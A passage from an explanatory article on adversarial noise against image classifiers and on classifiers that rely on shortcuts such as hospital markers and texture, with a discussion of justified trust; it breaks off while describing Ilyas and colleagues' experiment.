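# Image classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons: adversarial noise, interpretability and trust

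## How an invisible change to an image puts a classifier's reasons in question

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus", usually with a confidence score. Since about 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rules such a network uses to tell a panda from a gibbon, and they can't simply be read off afterwards.

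Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that networks with good test scores change their answers when someone adds a carefully chosen pattern, too faint for people to notice, to the picture. This led to two disputes. One is about whether the changed answers show that the networks rely on the wrong things in the picture or have a more innocent explanation. The other is about whether people should trust a classifier only when they can inspect its reasons, or whether good results on sound tests are enough.

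### Training, testing and features

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all. The classifier is a function of those numbers with adjustable parameters, written θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier's output for picture x fits the correct label y. The loss is near zero when the classifier gives the correct label almost all of its confidence, and large when it confidently gives another label. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small over a set of labelled pictures.

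The search uses the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. The training program computes this list for a small batch of pictures, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the step many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure restricts the classifier to features such as fur or ears, so it can learn to use any regularity in the pictures that lowers the loss.

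Researchers test a trained network by measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of pictures kept out of training that it labels correctly. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training pictures. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that the network GoogLeNet has a first-guess error rate of 31.3% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It is right about 69% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for blind guessing. But the held-out pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so a regularity peculiar to that source helps on both. A high score is evidence that the network has picked up regularities that hold for more pictures of the same kind, but it doesn't show which regularities they are.

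A feature, in this literature, is any function of the image whose value the classifier can use to predict the label. "Has pointed ears" could be one. So could the average blueness of the upper half, or a weighted sum of all 150,528 numbers for which no language has a word. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, treat a feature φ as giving each label a score, and call it ρ-useful if the score for the correct label, averaged over the data, is at least ρ:

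$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{1}_y\cdot\phi(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

Here 𝒟 is the source of labelled pictures, and 𝟙_y picks out the score for the correct label. Under this definition, a feature doesn't have to be noticeable to people or related to the object in the picture. It can therefore be useful in this sense even if nobody would want the classifier to use it.

### A search for the worst small change

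One can also take the gradient with respect to the picture. It then lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. Someone who wants the classifier to fail leaves the network alone and moves the picture uphill, towards higher loss. To keep the change invisible, they set a perturbation budget ε and look for the pattern δ that does the most damage within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

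The condition under the "max" means that no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Since ordinary image files store each value in steps of 1/255 of the full range, researchers usually write ε as a fraction such as 4/255 or 8/255. Some researchers instead limit the size of the change over the whole picture. If the classifier mislabels the altered picture while people see the same thing as before, the picture is an adversarial example.

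Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label first and then looked for the smallest change, over the whole picture, that would produce it. They did this for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, for a much larger network trained on YouTube images, and for small networks that read handwritten digits from a collection called MNIST. They found such a change for every picture they tried. One figure shows photographs, chosen at random, that were all labelled correctly before the change and "ostrich" after it. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

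The direction of a change to an image affects a classifier's accuracy far more than the size of the change. On images of digits, an adversarial pattern with a typical size of 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1, more than fifteen times as strong, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether the patterns would fool networks other than the one they had attacked. They split the MNIST training pictures into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each. Digits altered to fool a network trained on one half fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, not much above the 2.4% error caused by random noise of the same size. When they scaled the same patterns up to a size of 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise. Networks with no training pictures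 in common therefore shared some of the weakness.

The researchers who discovered this were puzzled that a network could generalise well and still be confused by pictures that look just like ordinary ones. They guessed that adversarial pictures are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to nearly every ordinary picture, as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such pictures occur.

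In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the fast gradient sign method, a quick one-step version of the search. They started with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018). They changed each pixel value by ε = 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image file after conversion to GoogLeNet's scale, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The added pattern is visible as coloured static only because the published figure amplifies it, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. It looks nothing like a gibbon, and GoogLeNet labelled the static alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with low confidence (Buckner, 2020, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*).

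An attacker with access to the network's parameters can often also choose which wrong label the network gives. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) shows an image of a golden retriever that a small ImageNet network labels "cabbage butterfly" after an invisible change. The demonstration program came with a commercial software package, and the only significant edit to it was replacing "great white shark" with "cabbage butterfly".

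An obvious remedy is to put the search inside the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack on one picture, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. The program takes several steps that change the picture to increase the loss, then one step that changes the parameters to reduce it, and repeats. This is called adversarial training, and it helps considerably but doesn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, Crawford and colleagues measured 94.1% held-out accuracy for an ordinary network, and 0.7% when they attacked it with a budget of 8/255. The adversarially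 trained network scored 87.8% on untouched pictures and 61.6% under the same attack. Researchers who work with ImageNet often use a smaller budget. The four main classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were all adversarially trained at 4/255.

### From the noise to the reasons

Many people have drawn a conclusion from all this that goes well beyond computer security. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

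1. The added pattern alters nothing that bears on the correct label. The picture still shows a panda.
2. The classifier's answer flips from right to wrong.
3. So the answer depends on something in the picture that is irrelevant to the label.
4. The network is the same function whether or not anyone has tampered with the picture, so the same dependence is at work on ordinary pictures.
5. So the network's held-out accuracy may rest, at least in part, on the wrong features.
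6. So held-out accuracy alone does not justify trust in the classifier.

In an early statement of this problem, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, one of the sham settlements that Prince Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great, because it works well on natural pictures but turns out to be a fake on images that would almost never occur naturally.

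That is a strong claim about concepts, but it allows that the classifiers work on natural pictures, and the same paper traces their weakness to the way many tiny changes add up in a nearly linear function. Other statements are more guarded. Mądry and colleagues wrote that current models do not learn the underlying concepts "in a robust manner", which leaves open the possibility that they learn them in a fragile one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) extends the worry to models that take both pictures and text, but claims only that networks "might" rely on superficial correlations.

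The flip is a measured result, and nobody seriously contests it. The premise that the pattern alters nothing relevant is less secure. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by the precision of the image file, arguing that it is not rational for a classifier to respond to a change smaller than the steps in which the file stores brightness. This works for very small budgets. At 8/255, however, the change is several times larger than the file's smallest step, so the premise rests on the fact that people notice no difference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that something people cannot notice can still be relevant to the label.

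The argument depends most on step 4, which moves from "this can change the answer" to "the answer normally rests on this". The second claim does not follow from the first. A strong magnet under a kitchen scale may falsify the reading, but the scale still measures the flour's weight when no magnet is there. To extend the conclusion from the panda to ordinary photographs, one needs evidence that whatever the noise acts on also contributes to correct answers when no noise is present. The change in the panda's label does not provide that evidence. Wiyatno and colleagues liken adversarial examples to visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. Such illusions reveal assumptions built into human vision, but hardly anyone infers from them that people recognise pandas for bad reasons. The comparison is limited, though, because people devise illusions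 by hand, whereas the search of 2013 found an adversarial version of every picture it started from.

### What "wrong feature" can mean

The phrase "wrong features" in step 5 covers at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Being right for the wrong reasons can mean relying on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label in the collected data but is not what the task is about. A classifier that learned "cow" from photographs of meadows may be using the grass, and one trained on X-rays may be using a marker that a particular hospital puts on its films. The cue predicts the label in that collection, including in held-out pictures, but stops being reliable under distribution shift, when the cow stands on a beach or the X-ray comes from another hospital. People can usually see a shortcut once someone points to it. Invisible static is a poor test for shortcuts because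 it leaves these visible cues in place.

A "wrong" reason can also be a predictive pattern that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues use the term non-robust features for patterns that predict the label on natural pictures but can be reversed by a change within the budget. If such a pattern held for pandas everywhere, it would be "wrong" only in that no person would use it. Buckner adds a category between signal and noise, the artifact, which is useful for prediction but is partly created by the processing. For example, a viewer can use a lens flare to locate the light source, although the streak is not in the scene itself. An invisible pattern could be an artifact of this kind, or it could be a genuine property of the object, like the colours in a bird's plumage that other birds can see and humans cannot. Buckner thinks we cannot determine which it is from its usefulness for prediction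 or its invisibility to people.

Finally, the noise may exploit an accidental quirk of the trained network that carries no information about the label in any collection of pictures. Such quirks can arise because training constrains the network's behaviour on the training pictures, but only loosely on inputs that fall between them. A quirk like this is hardly a feature, and if the panda's noise works through one, the change of label reveals little about how the network recognises ordinary pandas.

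Crawford and colleagues tried to tell accidents from invisible patterns by experiment. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points and checked whether the altered picture also shifted their answers. If it did, the noise had probably changed a pattern in the data that all the networks had learned. If it affected only the attacked network, the cause was probably a quirk of that network. They scored each successful attack, with 0 for no effect on the other networks and 1 for an effect as large as the difference between two real pictures with the two labels. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at a noise budget of 3/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

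Both kinds of weakness exist, at least in that setting, and accidents account for more of the successes when the budget is small. A further check supports this. The researchers built pictures to fool one network but not the others, then flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them slightly. About 86% went back to their original label, whereas ordinary adversarial pictures kept the wrong label about 95% of the time under the same treatment. However, the method would misclassify a quirk common to all five networks as a pattern in the data, and the networks could share such a quirk because they have the same design and training procedure. Crawford and colleagues regard the difference between the two kinds as one of degree.

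### Felt trust and justified trust

People can trust a system without that trust being justified. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) describe trust as the belief that a system will keep to some "contract", held by someone who accepts the risk that it won't. A system is trustworthy if it is able to keep the contract, and trust in it is warranted if that ability causes the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface is well made. The user may turn out to be right, since projects with large budgets tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But the trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if a worse model were put behind the same interface. They suggest testing for this by measuring people's trust, deliberately making the model worse, and measuring their trust again.

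Definitions of justified trust vary. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls trust justified when a person's behaviour suits the system's trustworthiness, and accepts that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Someone who trusted a trustworthy system on a lucky guess would meet that definition. A stricter definition is more useful for classifiers, in which trust is justified only when it rests on evidence that would probably have been different if the classifier had been unfit for the job.

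Evidence for trusting a classifier can come from its reasons or its results. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, or one with a long record of correct diagnoses. According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust based on reasons requires a person to understand how the model actually reaches its decision and to find that this matches what they expect of a sound decision process. Trust based on results requires tests that resemble the conditions of use, and Jacovi and colleagues consider ordinary test sets an imperfect substitute.

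How much the panda example should reduce trust therefore depends on the contract. If a network has to read road signs that vandals may have altered, an accuracy of 0.7% under attack is reason enough not to trust it, even without a theory of features. For a network that sorts holiday photographs no one has tampered with, the noise matters only if it reveals something about how the network handles ordinary pictures. Finding that out requires looking at what accurate classifiers use.

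## The case that accurate classifiers often use the wrong features

Even without adversarial noise, there is reason to doubt that an accurate classifier uses the right features. Held-out pictures share the peculiarities of the training pictures, so a classifier that depends on a misleading cue scores well on both. A larger test set doesn't help, because the cue matches the label in the extra pictures too.

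### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose that in a collection of cow and camel photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand, because of where the animals live. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand would be about 95% accurate on held-out photographs from the same collection.

In a zoo, the ground may have nothing to do with the animal. If a share g of the pictures of each animal shows grass, the rule is right for a share g of the cows and 1 − g of the camels, which gives an accuracy of

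$$\tfrac12\,g+\tfrac12\,(1-g)=\tfrac12$$

That is 50% for any g, no better than tossing a coin. The rule is always wrong for cows on sand and camels on grass, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 0%. Nobody could tell that from its average accuracy of 95%.

Using the animal's shape as well as the background may not correct any of the 5% of pictures that the background alone gets wrong. Suppose the network has a shape cue that is right 90% of the time on either kind of ground, and a picture has a cow-like shape on sand. The sand favours "camel" by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, while the shape favours "cow" by only 9 to 1. Together the odds are 19 to 9 for "camel", a probability of about 68%. A classifier that combined the two cues perfectly would therefore give the same answer as the background rule on every picture, and the shape would change only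 its confidence. The shape would change some answers only if it were right more than 95% of the time. Relying on the background is the best policy for this collection, so it isn't a failure of training.

Real training probably favours the background even more, because networks tend to learn simple features first, which is known as simplicity bias. The colour of the ground is much easier to compute from pixel values than the outline of a cow in any pose. Once the network uses the colour, its loss on 95% of the pictures is already low, so those pictures contribute little to the gradient and do little to make the network learn the outline. The other 5% still affect training, but a large network can memorise a few exceptions without learning anything that helps on new pictures. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* gives the example of a horse detector that depends on green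 grass, which may work in Spain, where the training pictures come from, and fail in snow-covered Siberia. It proposes treating easily learned features with suspicion.

### From a clever horse to a horse classifier

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts the case of Clever Hans, a famous horse that seemed to understand human language. Careful examination showed that he relied on subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions, and that he couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces. Machine-learning researchers now speak of "Clever Hans" behaviour when a model gets right answers from an unintended cue. The case is a useful lesson about testing, because the examiners exposed the shortcut by hiding the questioner's face, and more correct answers with the face visible would not have revealed it.

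Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a text tag in the lower left corner naming the source. The classifier had excellent held-out accuracy on horses, but it had learned to use the tag. It was a Fisher vector model rather than a deep network. This older design summarises the statistics of many small patches of a picture in one long list of numbers.

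Researchers discovered the tag through a heatmap, a picture that shows how much each part of an image is said to have contributed to the classifier's answer. For some horse photographs, the heatmap marked the corner with the text instead of the horse. To check this, the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, which made the model's "horse" answer much weaker. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the model had labelled correctly, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

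Cutting out the tag made almost no difference to a deep network trained on the same photographs, but that network used a different shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed this shortcut when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and noticed it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into clusters. Both faults were accidental, but other researchers have built classifiers with such faults on purpose, like the one that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

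The tag explains only part of the Fisher vector model's success, however, because four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. For other pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the model used the horse and rider, or the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. Whether a classifier uses a sound feature can therefore vary from picture to picture.

### X-rays and the hospitals they come from

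A classifier that misses a case of pneumonia can harm a patient. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that look for pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The main measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

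A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Mount Sinai recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of its X-rays and NIH in 1.2%, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH ones, both lower than its score on the combined set, as one would expect if much of its success came from telling the hospitals apart.

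A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, but the network could identify the hospital without it. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that the other clues were subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress their images.

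This shows only that the information is available, not that a pneumonia network uses it. To find out, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each set and tested it first on new patients with the same split, then on the Indiana X-rays.

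| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from didn't predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on X-rays from its training hospitals and from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from its training hospitals, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. This is the study's best evidence, because the researchers created the misleading cue themselves and could watch its effect. The networks trained on imbalanced data may also have done worse in Indiana than the one trained on balanced data, but this is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed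 pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

The researchers also trained networks on one hospital at a time. These networks did worse at the other training hospital than at their own, but not significantly worse in Indiana. Overall, performance was lower on outside data in three of five comparisons. Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either, because a network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department).

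The same problem was more extreme in networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Several research groups reported high accuracy, but many had taken all their positive examples from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model. Their positive examples were 408 X-rays, largely from figures in scientific publications, and their negative ones came from the NIH collection of 112,120. The model lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia.

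DeGrave and colleagues tested two less troubling explanations for the loss. The model might have had enough capacity to pick up odd details, but simpler models lost just as much. The published figures might have shown unusually clear cases, so the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. They then edited the X-rays, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done with their pictures. When they swapped the left–right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's estimate moved towards the disease status that usually went with the new marker. It moved significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

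They also found that the usual remedy, testing a network on X-rays from a different hospital than the one it was trained on, can miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still do well when tested at the other hospital. Zech and colleagues mention a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A network may learn to detect the drain, which is a reliable sign in any hospital, and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

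DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance vanished on outside data, and some of the rest may have relied on shortcuts common to the hospitals. The exact share is an inference, because no experiment isolated the genuine part. The models did use some genuine signs, however. When the researchers trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers. Better data collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

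In a 2024 study, researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Some news reports mistook these moderate scores for the share of correct answers. Networks could also identify a patient's sex from the X-rays with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and race with 92.1%, according to ZME Science. Drinking habits may well differ between these groups, so a network could predict beer avoidance better than chance without any sign of beer in the knee. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove these clues were only marginally successful, because the networks then used other patterns. The researchers cautioned that a model that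 can learn a clue doesn't necessarily use it when trained for another task.

### Texture, shape and fragments

In ordinary photographs, a classifier may attend to the right object and still recognise it in a way people would not. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures whose shape and texture come from different kinds of object. A program kept the outlines of one picture and repainted it with the surface pattern of another, for example giving a cat the skin of an elephant. People and four networks trained on ImageNet then sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories, such as "cat", "elephant" and "bottle".

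Shown a cat with elephant skin, people usually answered "cat" and the networks usually answered "elephant". Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the network ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

The explanation lies largely in the data, as the cow and camel example suggests. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape. The correct label was still among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Small patches of texture are therefore enough to classify most of the pictures by this measure. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The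 patch network scored only 10.0% on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the original pictures.

Texture differs from the copyright tag because elephant skin is part of the elephant, whether it is on the savannah or in a zoo. Texture is a "wrong" feature only in the sense that people would give it less weight, or that it fails when the surface changes. Using shape did have a practical advantage, since the network trained on repainted pictures coped better with every kind of distortion tested except blurring. But its first guess was right on only 60.2% of normal ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of picture, and then again on the normal ones, raised this to 76.7%.

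*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) looks for sets of pixels that are enough for a network to give a confident answer when the rest of the picture is missing. If a network can detect cancer from pixels that show only a ruler, for instance, something is wrong. Overinterpretation means finding strong evidence for a label in regions where people see nothing meaningful, and the study found it in popular networks on standard benchmarks. Averaging several networks, or hiding random parts of the input during training, made the sufficient pixels more meaningful but didn't eliminate the problem. Meaningless fragments can be enough for a confident answer, but it is less clear how much they contribute when the whole picture is visible, because several different sets of pixels may each be enough for the same answer.

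### Newer models

The networks in these cases follow designs from 2017 or earlier, and researchers have since moved to much larger models trained on far more varied data. A larger collection of images makes some coincidences rarer, so a model trained on photos of cows from many countries is less likely to depend on grass to recognize them. But the argument is about the data and the test, so it can still apply to a better network.

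The problem persists in medicine. *RoentMod*, a 2026 study of chest X-ray models, reports that hospitals have been slow to adopt them partly because they perform poorly on unfamiliar data, and suggests that shortcuts may be one cause of the poor performance. *SHORTKIT-ML*, also from 2026, notes that developers often build many medical tools on the same large pre-trained model, and that any shortcut in that model can pass into all of them. *Mask of Truth* compared scores after covering different parts of medical images. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in glaucoma detection, where it cautions that a model can look at the correct region and still use the wrong feature in it.

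In the preprint *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer written questions about pictures. They gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six standard benchmarks without the pictures, and didn't tell the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. The researchers also asked leading models 200 other questions about pictures that didn't exist, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

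They also trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays. On held-out questions it outscored all the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the background rule in the cow and camel example, the model did well using the wrong features, and its result was even better. It could predict the answers from the wording of the questions and the structure of the benchmark, which were the same in the held-out questions.

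The 70–80% figure overstates the problem because a model can get some answers right by guessing. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, where blind guessing would give about 50%. On MicroVQA, which has questions about microscope images with five possible answers, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the pictures and about 44% without them. It therefore kept 71% of its accuracy without the pictures. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers that share to about 57%, which is still high for a test of vision.

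Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture. This left 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions, and GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them. That is lower than blind guessing would score, which suggests the filter is too strict. It removes questions that a model got right by luck, and if that model gives the same answer to a remaining question with and without the picture, the answer must be wrong. The researchers recommend using the filtered tests only to compare the models used in the filtering, and they don't claim that models never use images.

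*Mirage Probes* (2026), a later study of two open models, suggests that such answers have two sources. In some cases the model seems to answer from the statistics of the text, and in others its internal state resembles that of a model given a picture containing the invented details. Cleaning up the questions would help with the first problem but probably not the second. Neither problem carries over directly to a plain image classifier, because it isn't given a question. But a high score on a visual test still doesn't prove that a classifier used what was in the picture.

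### Visible shortcuts and invisible noise

These cases make it hard to argue that a classifier with high held-out accuracy must be using the right features. But most of their cues, such as the tag, the blue border and the elephant skin, are visible, so the claim that invisible noise exposes the same fault needs further evidence.

A classifier can resist adversarial noise and still use the wrong features. Suppose it tells cows from camels by the average greenness of the picture, and a typical grass picture is 30 brightness steps, out of 255, above the threshold between the two answers. Noise with a budget of 8/255 can lower the average by at most 8 steps, so the answer stays the same, yet the classifier would be wrong about every cow on a beach. Another classifier might judge animals entirely by their shape but compute the shape in a way that faint noise can upset, so its failure under attack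 would not be evidence that it relied on grass or sand.

The hospital X-rays are the example closest to the panda. The network could tell that an X-ray came from the NIH from most regions of the image, including regions without a token or any other mark that a person would notice. So a network can learn useful predictive patterns from ordinary data even when people overlook them. Connecting these patterns with the panda would require showing that a change within a small perturbation budget could reverse them, which Zech and colleagues didn't test.

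## The case that the invisible features are real evidence

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial noise in ordinary photographs changes real evidence about the label. They reason that training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that helps and has no reason to prefer ears or a tail. Some helpful patterns are too faint for people to see, and a little noise can reverse them. On this view, the classifier gets the altered photograph wrong because it follows real evidence that people don't use.

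If this is right, the argument from the panda is wrong to assume that the noise is irrelevant to the label. The noise that makes one network classify an image as a ship would contain real evidence of ships, so, oddly, another network should be able to learn about ships from the noise alone.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are simplest for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature f so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. In this setting it is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

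$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label. The formula therefore means that the feature points to the correct label on average, with a strength of at least ρ.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still does this after an attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

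The average is again over the data, and "min" selects the most damaging change within the budget ε for each picture. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

Suppose each picture consists of two independent measurements, A and B. A averages +10 for one class and −10 for the other, with a spread of 10 around each average. B averages +1 and −1 for the same classes, with a spread of 0.5. After rescaling, the usefulness of A is 0.71 and that of B is 0.89. An attacker who can move the picture by a distance of 2 reduces these to 0.57 and −0.89. So A is robust and B is not, even though B is the better guide to the label.

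If the spreads are bell-shaped and the classes equally common, the most accurate classifier gives B forty times the weight of A. It is right 98.7% of the time on ordinary pictures but only 9% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses A alone is right 84% of the time on ordinary pictures and 79% under attack. Ordinary training favours the first classifier because the loss does not depend on whether the features used are robust. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a similar model mathematically and found that adversarial training in effect adds uncertainty to fragile measurements such as B. The classifier relies on them less as the budget grows.

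For features that are weighted sums of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, splits usefulness under attack into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The list a contains the weights. The top of the fraction is the furthest a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and the bottom is how much the sum varies among ordinary pictures. A feature that varies little, like B, is therefore easy to reverse.

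Goh then looked for such features in the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The basic patterns in the data with the finest detail were the least robust and the least useful, and no single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile. But adding up many weak, fragile patterns produced a feature that was clearly both. A non-robust feature may therefore be a sum of many tiny differences, which would help explain why nobody can point to one in a picture.

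### A training set without the fragile features

If the fragile features in the data cause the weakness, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They took a training picture, say of a cat, and recorded the values in the network's last internal layer, just before it chooses a label. Then they picked another training picture at random, say of a lorry, changed it gradually until it produced nearly the same values, and labelled the result "cat".

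The rebuilt picture contains the features that the robust network measures in cats. Everything else in it comes from a randomly chosen picture and so shouldn't predict the label. The researchers rebuilt every training picture this way and trained a new network on the results by the ordinary method. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

They limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0.5, an attack spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can change each number by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

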